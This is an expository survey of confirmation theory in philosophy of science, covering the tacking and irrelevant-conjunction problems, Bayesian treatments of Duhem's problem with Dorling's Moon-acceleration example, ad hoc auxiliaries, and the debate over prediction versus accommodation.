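Park argues that Gemes's definition is too strict. Let H be "Lassie is a mammal", A be "if Lassie is a mammal, Lassie II suckles milk" and E be "Lassie II suckles milk". Park thinks that E clearly confirms H, but on Gemes's definition it does not. Gemes replies that the example looks convincing only because the names suggest that Lassie is the mother of Lassie II. If A also stated this and the general claim that the offspring of mammals suckle, his definition would count E as confirming H. Without these additions, the example has the same form as the case of Boyle and the cheese. Gemes's brother has a puppy, Bronte, who suckles. So for any object, it is true that if the object is a mammal, Bronte suckles,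 and by Park's reasoning Bronte's suckling would confirm that the object is a mammal.

The charge that Gemes's definition is too lax can be illustrated with a theory that has two axioms, "all dogs are mammals" and "if Lassie is a mammal, it is raining in Seoul". Given that Lassie is a dog, the theory entails that it is raining in Seoul, and the derivation needs both axioms. So on Gemes's definition, rain in Seoul confirms that all dogs are mammals. Gemes answers that evidence confirms an axiom relative to the rest of the theory as well as to the background knowledge, and that the odd result comes from the strange second axiom. Anyone who still wants to exclude the case could restrict theories to general laws, since the second axiom is not one.

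His answer about Lassie's offspring is convincing, but his answer about Seoul has a drawback. If support for one axiom is relative to the others, it is no stronger than our reasons for believing the others, and the definition includes no test of those reasons.

Gemes also changed his mind about the whole approach. In 1998 he thought it rested on a mistake, because it let evidence support only hypotheses that entailed that evidence, and never a claim about the next case. By 2005 he had noticed that his selective version could safely adopt the rule that made the simple version fail. A white swan confirms "all swans are white", and this support passes to the content of the generalisation, including the claim that the next swan is white. It does not pass to the claim about cheese, because the swan never confirmed that claim.

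He still accepted Park's wider conclusion that no purely formal definition covers every case. If the gun that killed Jones belonged to his business partner Smith and had only Smith's fingerprints on it, and Smith had a motive, we have evidence that Smith is the murderer. But "Smith murdered Jones" entails none of this. The definition also leaves out statistical hypotheses, which make their evidence probable without entailing it.

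### More probable, but by less

A probabilistic account of confirmation covers such cases, as well as every case of hypothetico-deductive confirmation in which H and E start with probabilities between 0 and 1. All probabilities here are conditional on A. If H entails E, then P(E|H) is 1, and Bayes' theorem reduces to P(H|E) = P(H) / P(E). Since P(E) is less than 1, E raises the probability of H. But "H and C" also entails E, so E raises its probability too, even though C is irrelevant.

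The usual reply is that E confirms "H and C", but by less than it confirms H. Suppose that H entails E and has a probability of 0.2, that E and C each have a probability of 0.5, and that C is independent of H and of E.

| Claim | Probability before E | Probability after E | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| H and C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

E doubles the probability of both H and "H and C", but "H and C" rises by less because it started with a lower probability. Adding another independent claim with a probability of 0.5 to "H and C" would halve the rise, from 0.1 to 0.05. E does not change the probability of C, so the whole rise for "H and C" comes from H.

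Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) prove the general result in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*. They call C irrelevant when adding it to H makes no difference to the probability of E, so that P(E|H and C) = P(E|H). The rise in the probability of "H and C" is then the rise in the probability of H multiplied by P(C|H), which in the example is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Their proof does not require H to entail E, or C to be independent of H. If H is "this coin is fair", E is "the first toss is heads" and C is "the second toss is heads", H may well affect the probability of C, but if the coin is fair, the second toss makes no difference to the probability of E. The reply depends on how we measure confirmation. If we use the ratio of the new probability to the old one, E confirms H and "H and C" equally.

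The other two difficulties also look less serious in terms of probability. Suppose that F, such as the claim about the raven, has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of H and E. Learning only that "E or F" is true would raise the probability of H from 0.2 to about 0.27, which is reasonable because "E or F" makes E more likely. But the person who saw the raven has learned F, and F leaves the probability of H at 0.2.

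For the trivial auxiliary "if H then E", suppose that H and E are independent and have the same probabilities as before, 0.2 and 0.5. Learning the auxiliary rules out the possibility that H is true and E is false, which lowers the probability of H from 0.2 to about 0.11. Learning E then raises it back to 0.2. E does confirm H relative to this auxiliary, but learning both leaves the probability of H where it started.

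### Objections to the probabilistic reply

In *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox*, Mayo (2013) is not satisfied that "H and C" gets less support than H alone. In her example, H is general relativity's figure for the bending of light, and C is the claim that the radioactive water from Fukushima is within acceptable limits. Following Glymour, she finds it no comfort that the light data confirm the conjunction but not C. For her, evidence supports a claim only if it comes from a test that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Someone who confirms relativity and then adds C would report success however contaminated the water was, so on her view the conjunction gets no support at all.

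A defender can reply that the conjunction could have been false in two ways, and that the data count against one of them. This makes the conjunction more probable, which is all that relevance confirmation means. The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Mayo's point that nobody has tested the conjunction as a whole. Jake Chandler, another critic, suggested in 2007 that we should ask which of two rival hypotheses the evidence favours. The light data are equally probable whether we combine relativity with the claim that the water is clean or with the claim that it is dirty, so they favour neither combination.

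Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, found that the usual reply has an unwelcome result when the evidence goes against H. Suppose an observation halves the probability of H, from 0.2 to 0.1. If C is irrelevant, the observation also halves the probability of "H and C", from 0.1 to 0.05. So H falls by 0.1, but "H and C" by only 0.05. In their imaginary dialogue, a Dr. Cheap adds unrelated claims to a failing hypothesis so that its probability falls by less. If he added enough of them, the drop would be almost zero.

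They want a measure on which adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis reduces the support it gets from favourable evidence but not the damage it takes from unfavourable evidence. They prove that none of eight well-known measures does both. They instead measure how far the evidence moves a probability towards 1 or 0, as a fraction of the distance it could move. In the favourable case, H goes from 0.2 to 0.4, a quarter of the way to 1, while "H and C" goes from 0.1 to 0.2, only a ninth of the way. In the unfavourable case, both go half of the way to 0.

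The alternative is to accept that adding an irrelevant claim C to a hypothesis H weakens evidence both for and against the hypothesis. Crupi and Tentori object that this cannot be right in general, because an observation that refutes H outright refutes "H and C" just as conclusively.

### Genuine confirmation

Schurz has come to think that dilution misses the main problem, which is clearest when someone attaches C directly to the evidence. "I feel good" raises the probability of "I feel good and you feel bad", but only because it is half of that claim. It may be no evidence about how you feel. The same problem can arise with generalisations. The observation that all the emeralds examined so far are green raises the probability that all emeralds are green. It also raises the probability that the examined ones are green and all the others are blue, because both hypotheses include the observation.

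In 2022 Schurz argued that evidence genuinely confirms a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of content parts that go beyond the evidence. The confirmation is full if the evidence raises the probability of every such part, and partial if the evidence fully confirms at least one such part and lowers the probability of none. If evidence E fully confirms H and is irrelevant to C, then E only partially confirms "H and C" and does not genuinely confirm "E and C".

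Full confirmation matters when evidence accumulates. Under suitable conditions, a long series of independent successes can bring the probability of a hypothesis as close to 1 as we like. But "H and C" can never be more probable than C. If C starts with a probability of 0.5 and nothing we observe bears on it, no number of successful eclipse predictions will raise the probability of "general relativity and C" above 0.5.

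Suppose that someone regards the colour of each swan as independent of the colour of every other, as if a separate coin toss had settled each one. For this person, observing a white swan makes it more probable that all swans are white, because it removes one possible exception. But the probability that the next swan is white stays the same, so the confirmation is not genuine by Schurz's standard. It would be genuine only if they thought that swans tend to resemble one another, and the rules of probability do not require anyone to think so.

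## Sharing blame and credit between a theory and its auxiliaries

The definitions of confirmation so far take the auxiliary hypothesis A for granted and describe only how the evidence affects H, but scientists are often unsure of A as well. If H and A together entail E, and E turns out to be false, then at least one of H and A is false. Duhem's problem is that the deduction does not show which.

Duhem compared a physicist whose prediction has failed to a doctor, in a passage that Mayo quotes in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997). A watchmaker can take a broken watch apart and examine the wheels one by one, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to work out from the effects on the whole body which part is diseased.

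### What Duhem claimed and what Quine claimed

The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the problem famous in his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". He credited Duhem with the view that we test our statements against the evidence together, not one at a time. He added his own claim that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. Philosophers often treat the two claims as one, called the Quine-Duhem thesis.

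Ariew (1984) shows in *The Duhem Thesis* that Duhem did not hold the second claim. Duhem described a timid scientist who protects the fundamental hypotheses by adding corrections and looking for causes of error, and a bold one who changes the fundamental hypotheses. He wrote that if both account for the experiment, logic allows both to be satisfied, but he did not say that both would always succeed.

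Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, objected in 1960 that nobody can guarantee this. Suppose that H and A entail E, but we observe O, which is incompatible with E. To keep H and still explain O, we need a new auxiliary that entails O when combined with H. A trivial one is always available, since "if H then O" will do, just as a similar auxiliary linked Boyle's reading to a Moon made of cheese. But logic does not guarantee that a serious one exists, and anyone who says it does has to find it. Quine accepted this, writing to Grünbaum that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial".

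The difference matters because some sociologists of science have relied on the stronger claim. They argue that if any theory can survive any evidence, social factors must explain why scientists prefer one theory to another. Ariew replies that this conclusion requires much more than Duhem's point, because scientists would also need to have many serious theories that fit the facts about equally well and no other rational grounds for choosing among them.

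### The Moon's acceleration

Probabilities might divide the blame between a theory and its auxiliaries, even if logic doesn't. The best-known attempt to show this is by the philosopher Jon Dorling, who published it in 1979 and simplified it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His example is the Moon's gradual acceleration, which astronomers had noticed by comparing ancient eclipse records with modern observations.

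In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the Moon's gradual acceleration, and astronomers took this as a triumph for Newton. In the 1850s Adams, who had earlier predicted the position of Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's calculation. The corrected calculation yielded only about half of the observed acceleration, so observations that had seemed to confirm the theory now contradicted the prediction. But astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and concluded that something, such as the friction of the tides, was slowing the Earth's rotation. If the days are getting longer and we time the Moon by them, the Moon will seem to speed up.

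In Dorling's reconstruction, H is the relevant part of Newton's theory, A is the hypothesis that nothing disturbs the Earth's rotation enough to matter, and O is the acceleration astronomers observed. Dorling guessed that an astronomer of the time, before learning how the calculation compared with the observations, would have given H a probability of 0.9 and A one of 0.6. He treated H and A as independent.

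He then estimated how probable O was in each possible case:

- If H and A are both true, the probability is 0, because together they entail a different acceleration.
- If A is false, it is 1/20, whether or not H is true. Some unknown influence is at work, and 1/20 is the chance that it would produce an effect in the right direction and within about 10 per cent of the right size.
- If H is false and A is true, it is 1/1000. Dorling thought that only about 1 in 50 of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how seriously astronomers took them, would make the Moon speed up by roughly the right amount. He multiplied this by the same 1/20 for getting the figure right.

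Multiplying the probability of each case by the probability of O in that case gives this table:

| Case | Probability before O | Probability of O | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006, which is the overall probability of O. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each case is its product divided by this total. O rules out the first row, so H is now true only in the second, and its new probability is 0.018 / 0.02006, or about 0.897. A is now true only in the third row, so its new probability is 0.00006 / 0.02006, or about 0.003. The probability of Newton's theory barely falls, and the auxiliary is almost certainly false.

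Dorling shows that A takes most of the blame even when it starts out more probable than H. If we swap the starting probabilities, so that H has 0.6 and A has 0.9, H falls only to 0.56 while A falls to 0.07. Even if A starts at 0.99 and H at 0.9, H ends at 0.75 and A at about 0.17.

The result depends mostly on the 1/50. If A were true, O could have occurred only if Newton's theory was wrong and one of the few suitable rivals was right. Most serious rivals, like Newton's theory, could not explain a long-term speeding-up. The 1/20 does not affect the result, because it multiplies every product in the table.

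A failed prediction counts much more against a theory when rival theories made the actual result likely. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Nearly every rival theory made it likely that they would rise, so when they did rise, Marx's defenders could not shift much of the blame onto an auxiliary.

A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable. Physicists once explained magnetism by tiny electric currents circulating inside matter, and the Einstein-de Haas experiment tested this by checking whether an iron rod rotates slightly when magnetised. Careful measurements found the rotation, but it differed from the prediction by a factor of two. The calculation was too simple to contain a mistake, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would explain the gap. Dorling puts the odds against some mysterious extra cause at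 1,000 to 1 or more. But a rotation so close to the predicted one would have been even less probable without circulating currents, so physicists reasonably counted the result in the theory's favour. The electron's spin later explained the factor of two.

### Learning only that something is false

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks that this kind of calculation sidesteps Duhem's problem. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) he argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. They hold that refuting "H and A" does not by itself favour blaming either one. Dorling's calculation also uses how well each remaining case accounts for the particular value that astronomers observed, so a sceptic could accept it and still say that the refutation itself does not divide the blame.

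Strevens therefore works out what follows if we learn only that H and A are not both true. H can then be true only if A is false. The probability of that case was P(H) × (1 − P(A|H)). The probability of everything that the refutation leaves open was 1 − P(H)P(A|H). Dividing one by the other gives the new probability of H:

P(H | not both) = P(H)(1 − P(A|H)) / (1 − P(H)P(A|H))

With Dorling's starting probabilities, the probability of H falls from 0.9 to (0.9 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.36 / 0.46, or about 0.78. A can now be true only if H is false, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13.

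| Probability of H before | Probability of A before | Dorling: H and A after | Strevens: H and A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.78 and 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 and 0.07 | 0.13 and 0.78 |

The two results differ because Strevens's formula rules out "both true" and scales up the three surviving cases in proportion, which amounts to assuming that O was equally probable in all three. In Dorling's table, O is only 1/50 as probable when H is false and A is true as in the other two surviving cases, which nearly eliminates that case. If we replace his 1/50 with 1, as we should when the main rival to H predicts O, his calculation gives Strevens's figures, 0.78 and 0.13. An astronomer who knows the observed value and accepts Dorling's estimates should use Dorling's figures. Strevens's figures show how much of the change comes from the refutation alone.

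In Strevens's formula, the starting probabilities determine how much a refutation counts against H, so he recommends that scientists test H with the most probable auxiliaries they can find. If A starts at only 0.6, refuting the conjunction lowers the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.78. If A starts at 0.99, the same refutation lowers it to about 0.08.

*Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger 2018) describes a lottery that Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman used in 2005 to object to Strevens's formula. H is the claim that the winning ticket is 1 to 5 or 11, and A is the claim that it is 4 to 9. We then learn that it is 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. This refutes "H and A", which is true only if ticket 4 or 5 wins. With twelve equally likely tickets, H and A each start with probability 1/2, and Strevens's formula reduces both to 0.4. But three of the seven remaining tickets make H true and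 four make A true, so H falls to 3/7 while A rises to 4/7.

Strevens replied that they had misread his central claim by taking his formula to give the whole effect of the evidence in every case. The formula gives the part that comes from refuting the conjunction, and this is the whole effect only if the evidence has no other significant bearing on H or A. In the lottery the evidence does have another significant bearing, because it also rules out tickets 10, 11 and 12. Ticket 11 would have made H true, and none of the three would have made A true.

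Dietrich and Honenberger think the condition is too restrictive, since real observations usually show more than that a prediction failed. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two treatments, also prefers Dorling's. Strevens still answers the sceptic he had in mind, because his formula shows that refutation by itself usually affects H and A unequally. But the inequality comes entirely from how probable H and A were before the refutation.

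### Is belief the right tool?

Mayo objects to both approaches because they depend on prior belief. She describes Dorling's calculation as a homework problem: start from the verdict scientists reached, and find degrees of belief that lead to it. Swapping the numbers for H and A would shift the blame to Newton's theory. The method shows which opinions would make a verdict reasonable, but not whether those opinions are reasonable. It also requires us to guess how strongly an astronomer would have expected the observed value before anyone had observed it, if Newton's theory were false. Mayo says she has no idea how to do that.

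She thinks that scientists test the auxiliary separately, without relying on their opinion of the theory. A doctor can test for a throat infection without listing every other illness that might explain the symptoms. On her account, we may blame the auxiliary only if the claim that it is false has passed a severe test, one that the claim would probably have failed if the auxiliary were true.

Mayo's main example is the 1919 eclipse. Starlight passing near the Sun bent about twice as much as Newton's theory predicted, and some of the theory's defenders proposed other causes. One suggestion was that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a large drop in temperature that nobody had observed. The physicist Oliver Lodge proposed an effect of the ether, a medium through which he hoped to communicate with his dead son. Lodge's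 beliefs may have made it rational, by Dorling's method, for him to blame an auxiliary rather than Newton's theory. But Mayo points out that nobody, including Lodge, offered the strength of their belief as evidence.

Some photographs from Sobral in Brazil caused the opposite problem, because they agreed with Newton's figure. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues discounted them after finding that the focus had changed, probably because the Sun had heated a mirror unevenly. They did not know the size of this change precisely enough to measure how much the light had bent. Newton's supporters had a strong motive to dispute this decision but found no good grounds for doing so.

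A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this. Showing that the shadow could not have bent the light enough makes it less probable that the shadow was responsible, and Bayes' theorem can take account of that. The disagreement is over whether confidence in H, together with the anomaly, is ever enough to reject A. In the Moon's case, Dorling's figure of 0.997 is the probability that something disturbs the Earth's rotation, whether or not it is the tides. Finding out whether the tides were responsible took evidence about the tides themselves and their effect on the Moon's distance from the Earth.

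Elliott Sober also objects to subjective probabilities in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004). He argues that if they only report one person's beliefs, they give nobody else a reason to blame one hypothesis more than another. He uses only likelihoods, the probabilities of the observation given each combination of hypotheses, and chooses an example in which experiments can establish these likelihoods.

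A man called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis. The test kit came either from a company in Madison or from one in Middleton, but we do not know which. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to have it. The probability of a positive result is:

| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

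Let H be that Newman is healthy and A that the kit is from Madison. Together they make a negative result almost certain, so the positive result counts against their conjunction. Whichever kit was used, a positive result is much more probable if he has the disease than if he is healthy, about 500 times as probable with the Madison kit and 198 times with the Middleton one. But the result is only weak evidence about where the kit came from. If he is ill, it favours Madison by a factor of 1.007, and if he is healthy, it favours Middleton by a factor of 2.5. Since we don't know whether he is ill, we cannot say which kit it favours.

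So the evidence can count heavily against H and barely bear on A, and we can show this without prior probabilities. This refutes the claim that evidence must affect both in the same way. The method is less helpful for Newton's theory. The companies could test people they knew to be healthy, but nobody can observe many worlds in which Newton's theory is false and count how often the Moon speeds up.

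Dietrich and Honenberger conclude that there are two problems. In the logical problem, we know only that H and A together entail E and that E is false. They think Duhem was right that this problem has no solution. In the epistemic problem, we also know something about H, A or the experiment, such as how well earlier tests support each part of the theory or how often an instrument fails. Scientists solve this problem every day. Dorling, Mayo and Sober all solve versions of it, but they differ in the kind of additional information they allow. Strevens tries to stay closer to the logical problem, but he too needs probabilities that don't follow from the entailment.

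Duhem thought scientists settle such questions by "good sense", judgement that goes beyond logic and that he associated with impartiality and honesty. Dietrich and Honenberger object that this gives scientists no guidance, because impartial people with no further information would suspend judgement and people who follow their intuitions may disagree.

### Dividing the credit

The same question arises when a prediction succeeds. If H and A together entail E, and E is true, the evidence might support H, A or both.

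Dorling's estimates also show how much Laplace's result would have confirmed H and A had it been correct. H and A would have entailed O, so the 0 in the first row of the table becomes 1, and the products add up to 0.56006. H rises from 0.9 to about 0.996, and A from 0.6 to about 0.964. The probability that Newton's theory is false would have dropped from 10 per cent to less than half of one per cent, whereas Adams's correction raised it only to 10.3 per cent. So it was reasonable for astronomers to celebrate the prediction's apparent success and to be little troubled when they learned that it had failed.

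Evidence supports H only if it is more probable when H is true than when H is false. Suppose that the rivals to H, combined with A, also entail E, and that if A is false the probability of E is 1/20 whichever theory is true. If A starts with a probability of 0.6, E raises it to about 0.97 and leaves the probability of H unchanged, so all the credit goes to the auxiliary. The discovery of Neptune was partly like this. It made it almost certain that an unknown planet had been disturbing Uranus, and it counted against Airy's idea that Newton's law fails at great distances. But it could not favour Newton's theory over Einstein's, because the two theories differ too little at that distance from the Sun for Galle to have searched a different part of the sky.

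If scientists were already certain of A, its probability could not rise, and any gain would go to H. Usually they are not certain, and a successful prediction can support the assumptions behind an experiment as well as the theory. The philosopher Marcel Weber gives the example of an experiment that Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl published in 1958. They grew bacteria in heavy nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and found that after one generation the DNA was of intermediate weight. Watson and Crick's theory, on which each new molecule keeps one old strand, predicted this result, while the rival theory that the whole molecule is copied intact did not. A defender of intact copying could have blamed the way the DNA was extracted. Weber argues that because Watson and Crick's theory explained the result best, the result also supported the assumption that extraction did not alter the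 DNA. Dietrich and Honenberger doubt that this always works, because scientists may disagree about which explanation is best.

A successful prediction can also count against a theory. Dorling imagines a test of extrasensory perception in which the subject correctly guesses all thousand cards. Let H be what believers claim about such powers, and let A be the hypothesis that cheating is impossible and the psychological conditions are ideal. H and A together predict the perfect score. But believers say that conditions are almost never ideal, and without ideal conditions even a gifted subject would make many mistakes. If H is false, earlier successes in the same laboratory suggest that people could cheat there, and a cheat could easily get a perfect score. Dorling therefore thinks the result would discredit the believers.

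### When a rescue is ad hoc

Scientists often respond to a failed prediction by replacing A with another auxiliary that makes H fit the facts. Critics call some of these replacements ad hoc, meaning that their only merit is saving the theory. Gershman (2019) notes that such auxiliaries can protect a theory from disproof but can also lead to discoveries, as the prediction of Neptune did. Le Verrier's extra planet was not merely ad hoc, because anyone with a good telescope could check whether it was there.

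A case from genetics shows what separates a good rescue of a theory from a bad one. Mendel's theory predicts that a cross between two hybrids will give three offspring with the dominant trait for every one without it. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported that crosses between yellow mice gave about 2.55 yellow mice for every one of another color, and that he could not find a yellow mouse that bred true. He suggested that germ cells carrying the yellow factor avoid combining with each other. Thomas Hunt Morgan suggested that germ cells that seem pure also carry a hidden factor. William Castle and Clarence Little suggested that embryos with two yellow factors die.

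Castle and Little kept Mendel's theory and gave up an unstated assumption, that all the embryos are equally likely to survive. The ratio prompted their suggestion that some embryos die, which also implied that these crosses should produce fewer young, and they did. Lindley Darden, who studied the case, recommends that scientists look for such implicit assumptions when they try to locate a fault.

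Mayo describes a researcher who expects a substance to cause lung cancer but finds no excess of cancer among people exposed to it. The researcher searches the data, finds that they took more vitamins, and concludes that the vitamins cancelled out the harm. This explanation fits the data, but a determined search would probably have turned up some compensating factor even if the substance were harmless, so the data are not a severe test of it. To defend the explanation, the researcher would have to show that vitamins protect people to that extent.

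A rescue is weak if the new auxiliary was improbable before the failure and nothing else has made it more probable since. Suppose that a theory has a probability of 0.9 but can explain the unexpected result only with an auxiliary whose probability, given the theory, is 1 in 1,000. A rival with a probability of 0.01 makes the result certain. The theory and its auxiliary together have a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, compared with the rival's 0.01, so after the result the rival is about eleven times as probable as the rescued theory. If independent tests had already raised the auxiliary's probability to 0.5, the rescued theory would be 45 times as probable as the rival.

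People who prefer to avoid such probabilities can make the same distinction by testing. Popper held that a hypothesis earns credit, which he called corroboration, by surviving serious attempts to refute it. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends his approach against Duhem's problem by arguing that auxiliaries can be corroborated too, so scientists can compare the records of H and A when a prediction fails, though an ad hoc auxiliary has no record.

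## Why surprising and new predictions count for more

Some successful predictions do more for a theory than others. Newton's laws entail that Saturn will rise tomorrow at about the time it rose today, but nobody celebrates when it does. Bayes' theorem explains why. When H entails E, with A taken for granted, the theorem reduces, as before, to

P(H|E) = P(H) / P(E)

A fulfilled prediction divides the probability of H by the probability that E had beforehand, so the less probable E was, the more H gains. Suppose that H starts with a probability of 0.1:

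- if P(E) was 0.8, the new probability of H is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125;
- if P(E) was 0.2, it is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the surprising prediction theorem. If E was already certain, P(E) is 1 and H gains no support from it, which is awkward when a theory explains a fact that scientists already knew.

E is surprising here if it would be improbable without H. If H were false, E would still have a probability of about 0.78 in the first case but only about 0.11 in the second. H's final probability also depends on its initial probability. If H starts at one in a million, a successful prediction that had a probability of one in a thousand raises H's probability only to one in a thousand.

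Precise predictions are usually less probable than vague ones. An astronomer who was sure an unknown planet existed, but had no idea where, would have given it a 1 in 18 chance of lying within Le Verrier's margin of 10° either way. If Le Verrier's theory had fixed the longitude to within 1°, the chance would have been 1 in 180, and success would have counted for more.

### Varied evidence

The same formula applies to a series of predictions. Each success divides the current probability of H by the probability of that success given the earlier ones. After twenty good readings from his tube, Boyle could be almost sure of the twenty-first, so it added almost nothing. In a long series of successes this must eventually happen, because a hypothesis that starts at 0.1 can rise at most tenfold, so most of the later successes must have been nearly certain in advance. The result of a test with another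 gas, or at a much lower temperature, is harder to predict from the earlier readings, so its success counts for more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the hypothesis that all mammals carry a certain gene. Researchers could support it by finding the gene in tigers and lions, or in tigers and elephants. The hypothesis entails both results, but tigers and lions are so alike that they might well share a gene that most mammals lack. Suppose the probability of finding the gene in both tigers and lions is 0.45, and in both tigers and elephants 0.2. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.1, the first result raises it to 0.22 and the second to 0.5. In experiments, most people, including children, judged the more varied evidence to be stronger.

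The theorem also helps us choose between tests. The hypothesis that all ravens are black passes a test when a raven turns out to be black, and also when something not black, like the grey crow, turns out not to be a raven. But hardly anything that is not black is a raven, whether or not the hypothesis is true, so checking non-black things gives the hypothesis almost no support.

### Does it matter when the fact was discovered?

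The formula does not include when a fact became known, yet many scientists and philosophers have thought that a theory deserves more credit for a fact nobody knew when it was proposed than for one its author already knew. A theory accommodates a fact if somebody built or adjusted the theory to fit it. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it.

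According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell argued that a theory cannot predict a surprising result by chance, so it must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that successful predictions seem to count for more because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. That reason strengthens the hypothesis, and a guess made without one gains no support from coming before the data.

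Popper counted a prediction as new if its outcome was not known when the theory was proposed. He held that a theory is corroborated by successful risky predictions, which we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. He did not think that corroboration makes a theory probable. His follower Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to research programmes, in which scientists keep a "hard core" of claims and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it. A programme makes progress if these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true.

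It is hard to see why the date a fact was discovered should matter in itself. In *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, Syrjänen (2022) imagines a theorist who does not know that another scientist has already discovered a fact E and is about to publish it. The theorist is as ignorant of E as if nobody had found it, so E should support the theory equally in both cases. In 1973 Elie Zahar, with Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit in mind, proposed looking instead at how the theorist built the theory. This led to the idea that a fact is "use-novel" for a theory if nobody used it to construct the theory, even if the fact has been known for centuries.

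Critics object that this makes the support for a theory depend on what its author was thinking. John Worrall, who developed the idea with Zahar, later answered that what matters is whether anyone needed the fact to arrive at the theory, not whether its author happened to use it.

### Facts that a theory was built to fit

Some predictivists went further and claimed that a theory gets no support from facts it was built to fit. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white balls. Someone takes out and counts all the balls, then concludes that the proportion of white ones is whatever the count gives. The hypothesis was built to fit the count, but Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, points out that the count also entails the hypothesis, so no evidence could support it better.

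Mayo diagnoses the mistake with a similar case, in which a teacher calculates a class's average test score from the students' scores. The hypothesis about the average was bound to fit the scores, whatever they were, but it has still passed a severe test, because a false average would not have fit them. The case is different if researchers compare many ways of bringing up infants with many later traits and report whichever links stand out. If they check 100 links, none of them real, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking significant, about five will do so by luck. As with the vitamins that supposedly cancelled out a substance's harm, such a search does not severely test the links it finds. On Mayo's account, severity is what matters, and novelty is only a rough guide to it.

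Worrall allows that a fact used in building a theory can support it, but only if there is already some reason to accept the theory's central idea. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the claim that light is a wave and sodium light has this wavelength, but only if there is already some reason to think that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that second result supports the wave theory itself.

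Howson gets a similar result from probabilities. Suppose two rival theories each start with a probability of 0.1, and P(E) is 0.2. The first has no adjustable numbers and entails E, so E raises its probability to 0.5. The second has an adjustable number that could have fitted E or any of the results that might have occurred instead. It gave no special reason to expect E, so the version that fits E started at only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. E raises that version to 0.1, the probability the adjustable theory as a whole had at the start. E therefore supports the adjusted version but leaves it a fifth as probable as its rival. The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on any dates. Howson adds that the advantage can disappear if the theory with no adjustable numbers was much less plausible to begin with.

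### Coin tosses and missing elements

The best-known argument that prediction does add something is in Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, reports the results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, including heads on the 100th, and is right about the first 99. Both have asserted the same 100 results, and the same 99 tosses support them. But the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about 1/2 in the first case and nearly 1 in the second.

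Maher's explanation is that the second person probably has a reliable way of predicting the coin. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that anyone had such a method, 99 correct predictions would make it overwhelmingly probable. Someone who reads back a list of past tosses gives no evidence of having one.

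Maher proves a general result under certain assumptions. One is that learning whether the person had seen the data does not by itself make their method look more or less reliable. The result can fail in odd circumstances. Suppose an experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in secret and asks for a full prediction only if the last toss was tails. Then a person who correctly predicts the first 99 tosses and says heads for the last is certainly wrong about the last.

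Marc Lange changed the story so that heads and tails simply alternate for 99 tosses. We then expect the pattern to continue, whether the person predicted the results or copied them down. Lange concludes that how strongly the results support a hypothesis depends on whether its claims are connected or just listed together. Correctly predicting a random-looking list is a sign that something connects its items.

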